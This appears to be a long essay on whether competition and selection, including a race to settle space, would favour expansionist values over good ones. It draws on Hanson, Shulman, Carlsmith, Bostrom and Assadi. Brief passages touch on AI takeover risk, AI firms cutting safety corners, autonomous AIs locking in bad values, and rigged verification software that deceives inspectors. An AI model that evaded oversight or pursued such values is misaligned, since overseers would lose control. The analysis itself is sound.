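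The objection about egoists who live forever is the hardest for Christiano to answer, because they would save as much as altruists do, and in the market model neither group would gain on the other. His argument is more convincing against short-lived people who spend on themselves, and Tomasik accepts that patient investors do better in the long run. The altruists' eventual share would then depend mostly on how much they own when long-lived, capable planners arrive.

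Tomasik guesses that the balance between egoism and altruism will be roughly what it is among powerful people today. He is wary of theoretical arguments for dramatic change in either direction, because people can easily construct convincing arguments for opposite conclusions.

### Can goodness compete?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked this question in a talk in July 2025 and separated several problems that people tend to run together.

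Human labour is the easiest case to assess. Carlsmith thinks that with sufficiently advanced technology, biological humans will be hopelessly uncompetitive at almost every job. But humans could still compete on behalf of their values if more capable workers serve those values. For example, parents can hire a security guard to protect their children without being good at fighting.

A second problem is that it may be harder to make AI systems pursue good goals than goals that are easy to measure, such as clicks. People who insisted on good goals would then face an extra burden, which AI researchers call an alignment tax. Carlsmith sets this aside as well, because good values might be at a disadvantage even if AI systems did exactly what their owners wanted.

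Competition can also leave everyone worse off, as in an arms race where both sides would prefer smaller arsenals. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about this problem because all parties have a reason to agree to stop, and better technology may help them make credible commitments.

He thinks the hardest case is one where strategy-stealing fails. His main example is the locust, an agent that wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. An AI that wants to make paperclips has a reason to save material for them, but a locust could burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. It also wouldn't agree to stop, because it wants to burn resources.

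In a toy model from the debate about strategy-stealing, two agents each own half of an old territory and compete for a new one of the same size. Each can burn some of its old holdings to compete, and the new territory is divided in proportion to how much each burns. If both value old and new territory equally, each burns half of what it has, and they split the new territory. Each ends up with 0.75 of a territory, but would have had a whole one if both had agreed to burn nothing.

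Now replace one of them with an agent that values only new territory. It burns everything it has, and the best response for the other is to burn about 0.21:

| | Share of the new territory | Total holdings |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that values only new territory | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Agent that values both | 0.29 | 0.59 |

The agent with the narrower goal gets more of the new territory and ends up owning more overall. Yet both agents would do better than in the table if they agreed to burn nothing and give the expansionist 75% of the new territory. So an obsession with expansion improves an agent's bargaining position without making agreement impossible. Agreement fails only if the agent values the burning itself, as Carlsmith's locust does.

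When questioned, Carlsmith admitted that this was "a little cheat-sy". He had chosen a rival that wants what everyone else would negotiate to avoid, and real competition may never produce one. But he told another questioner that selection could still lead towards locusts in small steps, if agents that value growth slightly more for its own sake do slightly better.

Carlsmith suggested several other ways in which good values might be a handicap:

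- Their holders may refuse to lie, cheat or steal.
- The most effective strategy may involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny, which a rival doesn't mind.
- They may have to protect frail biological humans.
- A rival that doesn't care what its successors value saves the cost of preventing drift.
- Some values may be easier to persuade people of than others.
- Less reflective or cautious agents may gain an advantage even when they are making mistakes by their own standards.

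These disadvantages differ in how much they matter over long periods. Protecting a fixed number of humans reduces a growing agent's eventual holdings by a fixed proportion, as in the earlier example. A moral rule that permanently lowers its growth rate reduces them by a proportion that increases every year. Some of the disadvantages could also affect bad agents, as another questioner noted. A cruel regime may have its own taboos or want to protect somebody frail.

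One listener thought competition might reward goodness, since companies succeed by giving people what they want. Carlsmith replied that markets serve preferences in proportion to the money behind them. If unconscious agents owned everything, markets would efficiently supply whatever those agents wanted.

The usual solution is to prevent more competitive agents from arising or growing strong enough to matter. This could mean banning the creation of locusts, or limiting reproduction, expansion and weapons. Carlsmith finds the idea frightening and compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because a prophecy said they would overthrow him. A power strong enough to enforce such limits could become a tyranny or prevent all further learning and experiment. Enforcement might also fail, because selection happens at many levels at once. Carlsmith nevertheless concludes that the best futures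 would probably require restraining competition a good deal, at least among locusts.

In the comments, one reader argued that the disagreement over strategy-stealing may come from two meanings of "values". The word can mean the habits by which a creature or culture survives, or goals that need not relate to survival. A planner can pursue such goals with any strategy that works. But traditions, instincts and friendships are themselves ways of behaving, so someone who values them can't adopt a more competitive strategy in their place without losing what they value.

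Another commenter thought Carlsmith was too worried about locusts. He put the chance that defence will be much easier than attack in space at perhaps 80%, so ignoring locusts completely might lose about 20% of the future's value. He reasoned that attacking distant resources uses up a lot of the attacker's own, so whoever gets there first can protect them with a small fraction of what they own. He acknowledged a major counterargument: the most efficient structures in space may be easy targets, and defending them could mean giving up that efficiency. If he is right about defence, an agent could use most of its wealth for whatever it values without losing the rest, and locusts would mainly threaten unclaimed resources.

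## What would a race to settle space select for?

Settlers who need few resources to defend their territory still have to reach it before anyone else does. As far as anyone knows, nearly everything outside the solar system is unclaimed, so the first arrivals could decide what happens to most of the reachable universe. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) uses economic theory to predict how they would behave.

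Some astronomers had already applied selection to this question and reached an optimistic answer. Michael Papagiannis thought the limits to growth would eliminate every civilisation that couldn't give up material expansion, leaving a galaxy full of "stable, highly ethical and spiritual civilizations". Carl Sagan and William Newman argued that aggressive civilisations would destroy themselves before they settled much of the galaxy. Hanson reached nearly the opposite conclusion by asking who would be at the front of an expanding wave of settlement.

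### Who stays at the front

In Hanson's model, a probe called a seed lands at an "oasis", such as a star, builds up resources there and launches more seeds. Hanson assumes that empty oases go to whoever arrives first, that nothing travels faster than light, and that technology has stopped improving. The settlers' values vary or can change, and each colony acts independently.

Suppose each colony at the front founds two more that also keep up with the front. A colony could trade some of that growth for speed, perhaps by launching earlier, and still found more than one. Its descendants would pull ahead and become the new front. This continues until colonies have no growth left to trade. At a stable front, each colony launches many seeds, but on average only one founds a new colony. After many generations, the settlers still at the front behave as if they wanted only speed, whatever the first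 settlers wanted.

In a slightly simplified form of the model, settlers at the front maximise their average speed,

$$\frac{x}{T}, \quad T = s + \delta + \frac{x}{v}, \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \frac{R(s)}{C\,A(x)} \ge 1 .$$

Here $x$ is the distance between stops, $s$ is the time a colony spends growing, $\delta$ is the delay in landing and setting up, and $v$ is the speed of a seed. $R(s)$ is what the colony has built up, $C$ is what it takes to build one seed, and $A(x)$ is the number of seeds the colony must launch for one to survive the trip.

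For example, suppose a colony starts with enough resources for one seed and doubles them every year for 40 years, until its raw materials run out. Seeds travel at half the speed of light, half of those remaining fail in each light year, and setting up a new colony takes ten years. After 40 years the colony can launch about a trillion seeds, enough for one to survive a trip of 40 light years. The cycle takes 130 years, so the front advances at 31% of the speed of light. If the colony launched after only 20 years, it would have about a million seeds, enough for one to survive 20 light years. That cycle would take 70 years, and the front would advance at 29% of the speed of light. The colony therefore spreads faster if it waits until growth slows. Hanson finds that this holds whenever the risk per light year is constant, and he infers that settlers with these preferences wouldn't leave our solar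 system until economic growth slowed here.

The example also shows why settlers would put so many resources into making seeds durable. If shielding halved the failure rate, a million shielded seeds would reach as far as a trillion unshielded ones, so settlers could spend a million times as many resources on each seed.

Colonies that fall behind the front stay longer at each oasis, accept poorer ones and keep trying to catch up. Hanson compares the wave of colonization to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling but leaves slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. He suggests that such a wave could have passed our region long ago and missed us, which would explain why we see so many unused resources and no aliens. Astronomers could test this by looking for a distant "wall" of activity where the front is now.

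He thinks perhaps the most serious gap in the analysis is that it doesn't account for slower waves. Settlers with other values could follow the first wave and use what it left behind. A second wave at 79% of the first one's speed would cover about half as much space, so slower settlers might end up with much of the universe.

### Life on the frontier and behind it

Ten years later, Hanson's *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* described the settlers themselves, about a million years from now. They live much as wild animals and subsistence farmers do, with few luxuries, because the resources for luxuries could instead speed up a colony's growth or a seed's journey. They use up each oasis without regard to what happens there after the seeds have left. Hanson thinks they could still find value, nobility and happiness in their lives.

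They also take enormous risks. Those at the front accept that nearly all their seeds will fail. Those slightly behind prefer to gamble, giving up a reliable middling speed for a chance to catch up. Some might cooperate along narrow "threads" of related colonies that avoid competing for the same oasis.

Hanson's analysis requires enough generations of settlement, enough variety in the settlers' personalities, and enough stability for descendants to resemble their ancestors. He gives at least a 5% chance that his assumptions will fit at least 5% of our descendants.

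The 2008 account also weakens the wildfire metaphor. A colony can stay competitive for a long time even if it occasionally leaves a few settlers behind to develop an oasis instead of chasing the front. Selection works only weakly against this because the colony loses so little by it. The settlers who stay can then fill the deserted oases around them, and Hanson assumes that invading even a moderately developed oasis isn't worth the effort. So the region behind the front, which is much larger than the frontier, could be full of life and might reflect values other than the rapacity the frontier might select for. Its character would depend on what the first settlers happened to want from those who stayed.

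### Eudaimonians and Locusts

Shulman took this possibility further in 2012 by imagining two neighbouring civilisations that start expanding at about the same time into an otherwise empty universe. The Eudaimonians like to turn star systems into large numbers of rich, happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argues that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive as the Locusts. As in the general argument from patience, they can expand at nearly full speed until they reach the most distant accessible galaxies, and only then spend resources on happy lives.

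The Eudaimonians' probes have to carry a few extra instructions. Any probe needs an AI, astronomical data and a library of technology, which might take up exabytes. An order to create happy lives later might add a billionth to that. Since data would be only a small part of the probe's mass, Shulman suggests that the order might slow the journey by a trillionth. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind. At close to the speed of light, they could make up the difference by launching four days earlier.

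How much a slower side loses depends heavily on that guess. Suppose the two civilisations start 10 light years apart in a universe that doesn't expand, and each star goes to whoever reaches it first. If the slower side's speed is lower by a small fraction $\varepsilon$, it gets a sphere around its home with a radius of about $10/(2\varepsilon)$ light years:

| Speed penalty | Radius of the slower side's territory |
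|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 500 light years |
| 1 in a million | 5 million light years |
| 1 in a billion | 5 billion light years |
| 1 in a trillion | 5 trillion light years |

In the real universe, expansion puts everything beyond roughly 15 billion light years permanently out of reach. With a penalty of a trillionth, the slower side's sphere would extend so far past this limit that the two sides would split the reachable universe almost evenly, but with a penalty of a billionth, the slower side would get less than 4%. Shulman notes that if resources were endless, even the smallest penalty would eventually be overwhelming.

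Meteorite impacts and the uneven spacing of stars would randomly vary the arrival times, making the result less sensitive to the penalty. If each side's arrival time at a distant galaxy has a standard deviation of 1,000 years, a side that is ten years slower on average still arrives first 49.7% of the time.

Shulman also doubts that the race would consume most resources. Locusts left far behind the front might dismantle whole solar systems to build rockets with a one-in-ten-trillion chance of catching up. The Eudaimonians would also burn resources at first, as long as they gained more than they burned. But as the universe filled up, there would be less left to win, and they would have no reason to burn the last places they reached. If they ended up with half of the universe and wasted little of it, the result could be half as good as if they had all of it.

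Hanson agreed that a group with a large share of the initial front could end up with a large share of the resources left unburned, but said this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. Another critic asked why anyone would give probes a benevolent goal that did not benefit the builders. Shulman thought that the first launches would need a huge mobilisation of resources, and that a plan to create Locusts would not inspire many people to contribute.

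### Few long journeys or many short ones

Hanson's settlers stop often, so selection acts over many generations. If each hop covers 40 light years, crossing a galaxy 100,000 light years wide takes 2,500 generations. Suppose one type of settler founds 1% more colonies per generation than another. The ratio between them will rise by 2% after two generations, and by a factor of more than 60 billion after 2,500.

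Two generations of probes might be enough to settle every reachable galaxy. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) proposes launching probes from our solar system directly to each one. Each probe would carry a replicator of about 30 grams, including an AI and manipulator arms, which would land on a planet or asteroid and build more probes to settle the rest of the galaxy. Fixed launchers would supply the initial speed, so the probes would need fuel only to slow down. A 35-tonne probe with a fission rocket could brake from half the speed of light, and a 5-kilogram probe with an antimatter rocket could brake from 99%. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that the launches would use about six hours of the sun's energy output. They count 116 million reachable galaxies at the lower speed and about 4 billion at the higher one.

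Hanson assumes that no seed can reliably cross a million light years in one trip, so stopping often is the fastest way to travel far. The disagreement is largely about how often probes fail. If half of the surviving probes fail in each light year, a million-light-year trip would need $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ probes for one to arrive, which is impossible. If half fail in each billion light years, 1,024 probes are enough for a trip of 10 billion light years.

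Stopping can help even reliable probes, because the expansion of the universe gradually slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies around it. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, reports that a probe launched at half the speed of light would reach 86% further if it stopped every billion years to accelerate again. But stops a billion years apart would still allow very few rounds of selection.

A critic of the direct-launch plan argues that a probe could bring the rounds back by gathering material and replicating in flight, then settle an entire galaxy as it arrived. If an inert probe landed 10,000 years earlier, its descendants could have spread only 10,000 light years from the landing site by then, even at the speed of light, leaving most of a large galaxy unclaimed. The travelling probes could also host societies that improved their own designs, so evolution could continue on the way.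 However, a probe has to accelerate anything it picks up to its own enormous speed, and another participant in the discussion doubted that this would ever be faster than flying straight there.

### What speed costs

Long journeys limit the number of generations, but rivals could still burn most of what they own to arrive first. Sandberg calculated how much speed this would buy. Suppose a group turns a fraction $f$ of its matter into probes and converts the rest into energy to launch them, with perfect efficiency. The probes then travel at

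$$v = c\sqrt{1-f^2},$$

where $c$ is the speed of light.

| Share of matter made into probes | Speed, as a share of the speed of light |
|---|---|
| 50% | 86.6% |
| 10% | 99.5% |
| 1% | 99.995% |

Going from the second row to the third means launching a tenth as many probes for half a percent more speed. Over a billion light years, the extra speed would still save about five million years, so a competitor might well accept having fewer probes. But faster probes suffer more damage from dust and radiation, and eventually extra energy no longer helps.

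A group can launch faster probes if it settles its own neighbourhood first. In one of Sandberg's examples, two groups race to a destination 200 light years away. The richer one launches immediately at 83% of the speed of light and arrives after 240 years. The poorer one can manage only 55% at first, but if it spends between about 7 and 40 years gathering resources from nearby stars, it can launch faster probes and arrive first. The richer group could have done the same, so Sandberg calls its immediate launch a major strategic mistake. If both groups know each other's plans and have mature technology, he expects the one with more resources to win. What the groups planned to do afterwards would then not affect who wins.

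Settlers wouldn't have to gather resources from far away to power their probes. The energy each probe needs grows roughly in proportion to how much time slows on board, while the resources within reach grow with the cube of the distance. To go from speeds at which time on board runs at half the normal rate to speeds at which it runs at a hundred-millionth of the normal rate, a group would have to harvest a region only 464 times as wide. Sandberg concludes that powering the expansion would use a very small share of the resources the settlers could reach.

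Waste could still be large if the rivals competed in numbers instead of speed. Once everyone's probes travel at the practical limit, each extra probe adds a chance of arriving slightly earlier or surviving when a rival's doesn't, so a group could put any amount of resources into building more. A fight over resources could also push settlers to use them too soon. Computation takes less energy at lower temperatures, and the universe is cooling, so a civilisation that waited could do far more computation with the same matter. Sandberg cites an estimate that using it too early could reduce the amount of computation by a factor of $10^{30}$.

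In a 2026 online discussion, people who had thought about the problem disagreed about how much of the available resources an uncoordinated race would use up. One thought that a small fraction could send an enormous number of probes at nearly the maximum speed, so using more wouldn't help. Another replied that the energy needed rises without limit near the speed of light, which would force rivals to use almost everything. A third doubted that getting slightly closer to the speed of light would give anyone a meaningful advantage, partly because the front would already be far away by the time settlers could harvest the matter behind it. The second then suggested that rivals could send more colony ships and warships rather than faster ones.

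Another participant had once thought Hanson was probably right that an uncoordinated race would waste most of the galaxy's resources, but after looking into it he lowered his confidence to about 30%. He pointed out that Hanson never estimated in his papers what fraction would be lost, and that it could be less than a millionth. If a race across the galaxy lasted a million years and the settlers used all the starlight emitted in that time, they would use about a ten-thousandth of the lifetime output of a star like the sun, which shines for about ten billion years. Such a star turns less than a thousandth of its mass into light, so they would use less than a ten-millionth of the energy in its mass. He added that settlers could probably reach every star in the galaxy in one or two hops, which would leave little time for values to evolve, though he was less sure about travel between galaxies.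 He thought extreme waste was plausible, but that nobody yet had a strong argument either way.

### Values that cause delay

In *What values will control the Future?*, Buhler (2023) set out the "grabby values selection thesis". It holds that some values encourage expansion more than others, so we should expect the more expansionist values to be more common among the civilisations that control the most resources. Buhler considers the thesis trivially true but is unsure how strong the effect would be.

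Buhler expects selection within a civilisation to be much stronger than selection between civilisations, unless a civilisation locks in its values before competition can change them. One commenter doubted that either effect was strong, because the people now competing to control advanced AI seem only somewhat more grabby than average. Buhler replied that the relevant race hasn't begun, since nobody is settling space yet.

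His main example is concern about suffering. Settlers who care only about creating good things can launch at once, whereas settlers who also fear creating terrible things may first spend years deciding whether and how to expand. This delay could set them back much more than the extra instructions on Shulman's probes would. A hundred years of debate wouldn't make much difference at distant galaxies if arrival times there vary by 1,000 years. But a rival from the same planet would reach many nearby stars before the debate ended, and could use those stars' resources to launch faster probes.

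The cautious side could avoid much of this delay by launching first and deciding later. Shulman's probes could carry a simple order to obey instructions sent after them. That wouldn't satisfy someone who objects to the launch itself, perhaps because the probes might be conscious and suffer on the way. Selection would therefore work more strongly against people who think settlement is wrong than against people who are undecided about what to do with the stars.

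### Would settlers become enemies?

Hanson expects settlers at the front to grow more alike, at least in how they travel. The philosopher Torres argued in Nautilus in 2018 that settlement would instead split humanity into many species. People would evolve biologically in their new environments, and they would change even faster by redesigning their own bodies and minds. Isolated populations would also develop their own languages, religions and politics. Eventually, some populations might not understand each other's motives, or even believe the others were conscious.

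Torres thinks this would lead to war through the security dilemma, in which each side arms itself for protection and the other thinks it is preparing to attack. On Earth, governments can reduce the problem by enforcing laws. But a message to the planet Gliese 581 d takes about 20 years to arrive, and a ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would take about 80. Threats of retaliation might not prevent attacks either, because with perhaps billions of species, a victim might never learn who had attacked. Torres concludes that settling space could make human extinction more likely.

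A reply to Torres, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, argues that distance protects people as well as dividing them. An invader has to carry everything across interstellar space, while defenders can concentrate their forces at home and destroy their own resources before the invader can take them. Billions of undefended stars would usually be better targets. The reply also rejects Torres's suggestion of weapons that could destroy galaxies. Pulling the Milky Way's stars apart would take more energy than 3,000 suns would release if their entire mass were converted to energy, and it would take tens of millions of years.

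These points are strong arguments against wars of plunder, but weaker ones against a pre-emptive strike, where the attacker wants safety instead of resources. Hanson also assumes that conquest takes a lot of resources, but he allows that long-range weapons might destroy an oasis using few.

The reply also argues that new kinds of minds will appear on Earth whether or not anyone leaves. If diversity inevitably led to war, we would have to suppress it here as well, which the reply calls repugnant. Rivals on the same planet are much easier to attack than rivals around another star. The reply adds that the problems of distance that Torres raises barely apply within the solar system, where messages take minutes or hours.

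Its treatment of selection is less consistent. It attributes aggression and territoriality to natural selection and expects minds that no longer reproduce biologically to lose both. Later it argues that an agent that wants as many spaceships as possible would defeat one that wants as many paperclips as possible, and would fill the universe with its own values. That is also selection, and it doesn't require biological reproduction. The spaceship-maximiser closely resembles a Locust.

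Torres and Hanson could both be right about diversity, because a race to settle space selects only for traits that affect the race. Hanson doesn't try to predict the settlers' art, languages or kinds of mind. Two groups at the front might launch nearly identical seeds on similar schedules, yet have little else in common. How far they diverged would depend on how faithfully they copied themselves and how often they stopped. Identical, error-corrected probes launched directly to their destinations would have few opportunities to change on the way, but their descendants could still change after settling.

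## What arrangements could stop selection from deciding the outcome?

A race to settle space selects for speed because nobody can call it off or change what the winners get. Bostrom thinks that if evolution leads to a terrible outcome by default, people can avoid it only by taking control of the process. They could prevent fitness-maximizers from arising or change the conditions of competition so that eudaemonic agents are the ones that spread.

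A society could try to prevent new variants from arising. Error correction can prevent accidental mutations, and biological parents could scan embryos for them, but learning and new combinations of modules would still produce variants. To rule those out, the society might have to ban experiments and enhancement and never reorganise itself. Bostrom thinks such a "fossilized world" would be undesirable in itself.

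Prevention also comes too late, because some people alive today would presumably upload if they could, make many copies of themselves and happily give up leisure to make more. Their copies would multiply even if nobody like them arose again. Bostrom sees no practical and ethical way to remove these people, so he calls prevention a non-starter as the main strategy. He would use it only where the harm is clear and prevention requires little sacrifice, such as laws against building powerful AI with goals hostile to human values.

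### Changing what is fit

The other option works because fitness depends on the environment, which includes laws. Prosecuting fraud, for example, makes it less profitable. Bostrom therefore rejects the complaint that such policies would help the weak and unfit, since a society's rules partly determine who is fit. The rules need only restrain agents that reduce the total room for eudaemonic agents, not favour eudaemonic agents everywhere. Many other agents would be harmless or useful, as most other species are to us.

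A ban on outsourcing would be the crudest rule. It would also make many jobs less efficient, because the scenario assumes that outsourcing is the most efficient way to do them. Bostrom prefers to tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that keep their eudaemonic traits, so that people still outsource the tasks where it helps most. He also mentions limits on what non-eudaemonic agents may own.

A small model shows how such a tax could work. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that everyone earns a return $r$, that fitness-maximizers reinvest all of it and that eudaemonic agents spend a fraction $c$ of it on other things. A government taxes the maximizers' returns at a rate $\tau$ and gives the money to the eudaemonic agents, who reinvest it. If eudaemonic agents own a share $p$ of all wealth, the difference between the two growth rates is

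$$g_E - g_M = r\left(\frac{\tau}{p} - c\right).$$

The eudaemonic agents gain share when $p$ is below $\tau/c$ and lose share when it is above. If they spend 10% of their returns, a 2% tax holds their share at 20%, and a 5% tax holds it at 50%. Even a small tax keeps them from vanishing, because each one receives more as they become rarer.

The model assumes that the government can tell which agents are eudaemonic. If it can't, selection will favour agents that look eudaemonic to the tax office but secretly reinvest everything.

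### Why a free market would not be enough

Bostrom has three reasons for doubting that a market would be enough to sustain eudaemonic life. The argument for relying on a market is that people who value such a life could spend their own money on it. Governments don't usually tax investment to encourage people to enjoy themselves, and it isn't obvious that they should.

One risk is that powerful fitness-maximizers might rob eudaemonic agents, in a coup or a series of small assaults, or influence governments to pass laws in their own favour. Eudaemonic agents could steal too, but they are less productive, so they would probably lose more than they took. Even perfect enforcement of existing property rights wouldn't cover the unclaimed resources of space.

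Agents can also lose their values over time. Suppose that each year 0.1% of eudaemonic agents lose their eudaemonic preferences, while 0.01% of other agents acquire them. Even if both types grow equally fast, the eudaemonic share falls towards one in eleven. Bostrom suggests "safety pacts" to slow this loss. For example, an upload could copy itself before making a change and authorise the copy to reverse the change if it turned out badly.

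The last problem is free-riding. Suppose a million people would each pay $100 to ensure that eudaemonic life continues, and a conservation fund could do it for $50 million. They would all be better off if each paid $50. But one person's $50 is a millionth of the total and will almost certainly make no difference, so each keeps the money and the fund never starts. A market can therefore let eudaemonic life disappear even if every participant wants it to survive.

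### Why one country can't do it alone

A country that taxed and subsidised in this way would have to compete with countries that didn't, which is the same problem Shulman saw with limits on copying. Suppose two economies start out equal, and the policy reduces one country's growth from 4% a year to 3%. After a century its rival's economy would be 2.6 times as large, and after five centuries about 125 times as large, so selection would now be acting between countries. Bostrom adds that the country might drop its policy long before then if its leaders foresaw that it would fall behind.

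Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution over the long run. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its supremacy and to control such things as taxation and territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. It could also be a moral code that tells its followers to favour one another, if enough people follow it that everyone else finds it worthwhile to join. All of these would be able to solve global coordination problems.

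Competition could lead leaders to give up good policies even if no one reproduces or dies out. Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, starts with companies or countries that cut corners on safety to win a race for advanced AI. In a recent economic model, strong competition can make such a race riskier, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. Dafoe generalises that competition gives decision-makers a reason to sacrifice anything people value if it reduces competitive performance. He suggests that global economic competition may already be eroding privacy and relative equality. In the long run, he thinks, competition could spread countries, companies or autonomous AIs that lock in bad values. He calls this value erosion.

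A common objection is that people's lives have improved over centuries of technological progress and rivalry between states. Dafoe (2022) replies that life did not obviously improve after earlier revolutions, such as the adoption of farming. After the industrial revolution, states and companies needed productive, educated workers, which may be why ordinary people gained wealth and freedom. If AI drastically reduced the value of human labour and governments' need for public support, that reason would disappear. Dafoe also thinks that because value erosion is slow, people have time to notice and respond but may never feel enough urgency to do so.

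If rivalry led to war, eudaemonic agents might still bargain for a place on the winning side. Bostrom expects shifting alliances that each include agents of both kinds. Advanced minds might also be able to prove, perhaps by letting others scan them, that they had permanently committed to an alliance. Eudaemonic agents who got good terms from the eventual winners might then be safe forever, because their partners couldn't betray them.

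This would work only if eudaemonic agents were worth recruiting when the war started and nobody used a weapon that killed everyone. The winning alliance would itself be a singleton, and Bostrom would rather create one directly and avoid the war.

### Laws for colonists

A singleton on Earth can't police colonists a thousand light years away, so Bostrom suggests giving every colonist a fundamental desire to obey the singleton's basic laws. These laws would require colonists to give their descendants the same desire, and to check each descendant or probe more strictly as technology improved, so that the chance of defection approached zero. If the singleton couldn't yet make this work reliably, it could postpone settlement.

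A falling chance of defection isn't enough if the number of launches rises too quickly. Suppose the first launch has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a defector, and each round has twice as many launches as the last. At a constant risk, a single round after ten doublings would produce about one defector. If the risk per launch instead fell to a quarter in each round, the expected number of defectors over all rounds would be

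$$0.001 \times \left(1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \dots\right) = 0.002 .$$

The checks therefore have to improve faster than the civilisation expands. They also have to detect changes that happen after a colony settles, which may be much harder than checking a probe before launch. A defector would do the most damage if it reached unclaimed territory, where it could grow without defeating anyone.

### Three conditions, any of which might be enough

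Assadi thinks a world government, strong multilateral coordination or a strong defensive advantage could each, in principle, prevent an evolutionary future.

The case for expecting a world government rests partly on the growth of human societies from bands to cities, empires and superpowers, and of life from single cells to ant colonies and wolf packs. Bostrom also relies on the human trend, and thinks a singleton is more likely than not to form eventually. However, no state has ever ruled the whole world. Today's global institutions mostly lack force, as Assadi notes. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, can't send an army into a country it believes is building a bomb, though it can withhold help with civilian nuclear power.

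A world government could also come from conquest. The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of the world economy from about 1% to about 15%, which means its economy grew about 17-fold relative to the rest of the world's. The same relative growth would take a country from 15% to about 76%, well below the 95% that Assadi suggests a similar acceleration might produce. This would still be an enormous lead, but it might not be enough for conquest. North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's GDP, yet its nuclear weapons and artillery give it far more influence than one would expect from its GDP.

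Groups can sometimes coordinate without a government over them. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey found a way to prevent overfishing. They limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each fisher then moved along one spot a day, so that everyone had a turn at the good ones. The fishers enforced the rules themselves. Countries have also limited CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer, without a world government to force them.

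These cases show that rivals can cooperate, but cooperation was fairly easy in both. A fisher who arrives to find someone else in his spot knows who has cheated. Giving up CFCs didn't threaten any country's survival. An agreement to limit reproduction or military technology would require rivals to give up much more, and they might not detect cheating until it was too late to respond.

The parties would also need a reason to trust each other's future behaviour. Suppose two countries agree that one would have a 60% chance of winning a war over some territory. They could divide the territory 60:40 and avoid fighting. But the country that got 60% would then be stronger, and nothing would stop it from demanding the rest. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Assadi describes two possible solutions. Countries could deposit large sums that they would forfeit if they broke the treaty,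 or they could jointly build "treaty bots", robots that enforce it.

Jointly built machines have their own risks. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants wrote software for a fictional disarmament inspection. The software had to look innocent to expert judges but certify fake warheads as real. The winning program could certify an object containing very little fissile material as a real warhead. Some writers expect advanced AI systems to avoid such tricks by showing each other their code. Assadi replies that if those systems resemble today's neural networks, they may learn little more from their code than we learn from our brains.

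Military secrets make inspection harder still, since a country that reveals enough to prove it is complying may also reveal its weaknesses. Dafoe thinks AI will be harder to control than nuclear weapons because its dangerous uses are harder to separate from valuable civilian ones and the technology is more widely spread. The advantage from pulling further ahead of rivals in AI may also never level off, whereas a country with 300 warheads gains little from one more.

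Agreement would be easier if people wanted the same things. Assadi considers the idea that people will have less reason to fight as they get richer, because each extra dollar matters less to them. He also considers several ways moral views might converge. Better social science could settle disputes that are really about facts, there might be moral truths everyone could discover, or people with different starting values might end up agreeing after enough reflection. But the argument from wealth depends on human psychology, which selection could change. Greater wealth would not make it easier to satisfy an agent that wanted resources without limit.

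### When defence is easy

A strong defensive advantage removes the need for groups to agree. If holding territory takes far fewer resources than seizing it, a group can live as it likes however rich its neighbours become. Assadi thinks the Andamanese, who live on islands in the Indian Ocean, may be an example. For a long time, the farmers who displaced hunter-gatherers elsewhere couldn't reach remote islands, and some Andamanese still live as hunter-gatherers.

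The sea protected them only until other people built better ships, so a defensive advantage has to survive later technology. The expansion of the universe may eventually provide one that does, because in tens of billions of years it will cut groups of galaxies off from each other completely. But until then, people who want to live safely by their own values would have to compete and put off much of what they value.

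Strong defences also protect people who do terrible things. Forethought's *a nightwatchman on every probe* argues that if defence is dominant, the rest of the universe might be unable to stop abuses in a distant star system. Even if abuses are very unlikely in any one system, they become almost certain somewhere as billions of galaxies drift away from their parent civilisations. For example, if a billion galaxies each contained a million settled systems, and one system in a trillion went badly wrong, a thousand systems would go badly wrong.

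Agreements about values might be hard to keep at these distances too. In one of Forethought's examples, Earl on Earth agrees to spend resources on "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. In return, Andy in the Andromeda galaxy agrees to run copies of Earl. Both would be better off, but neither could easily check that the other was keeping his promise. Even an honest report would be about 2.5 million years old when it arrived, because light takes that long to travel between the two galaxies. Defensive advantage might therefore let good values survive without giving anyone much influence over what happens elsewhere.

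### A lower bound on the risk

Assadi turns his three conditions into a formula. Let $G$ be a world government, $C$ strong multilateral coordination and $D$ a strong defensive advantage. Then

$$P(\text{evolutionary future}) \ge P(\text{no } G) \times P(\text{no } C \mid \text{no } G) \times P(\text{no } D \mid \text{no } G, \text{no } C).$$

Suppose you think there is a 70% chance that no world government will form. If none does, you think there is a 70% chance that strong coordination will fail too, and if both fail, a 60% chance that defence won't have a strong advantage. The probability of an evolutionary future is then at least

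$$0.7 \times 0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.294,$$

or about 29%. These figures are only an illustration, and Assadi doesn't defend any particular estimate.

The result is a lower bound only if an evolutionary future is certain when all three conditions are absent. If competition would produce one only 80% of the time in that case, the bound falls to about 24%. Competition might, for instance, happen to favour something people would have chosen anyway. The true probability can also be higher than the bound, because none of the conditions guarantees success. If an evolutionary future were certain without any of the conditions, and still occurred a quarter of the time when at least one was present, its total probability would be about 47%.

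The formula also assumes that humanity survives and keeps control of its AI systems long enough for competition to take effect. Assadi adjusts for this by multiplying the result by one minus the probability of an earlier catastrophe. A 10% chance of extinction or an AI takeover would reduce the result from 29.4% to 26.5%.

The second and third probabilities are conditional. If there is no world government, that may be because countries distrust each other or can't detect cheating, and either problem would also make a treaty less likely. If that raised the chance of failed coordination from 70% to 90%, the bound would rise to about 38%.

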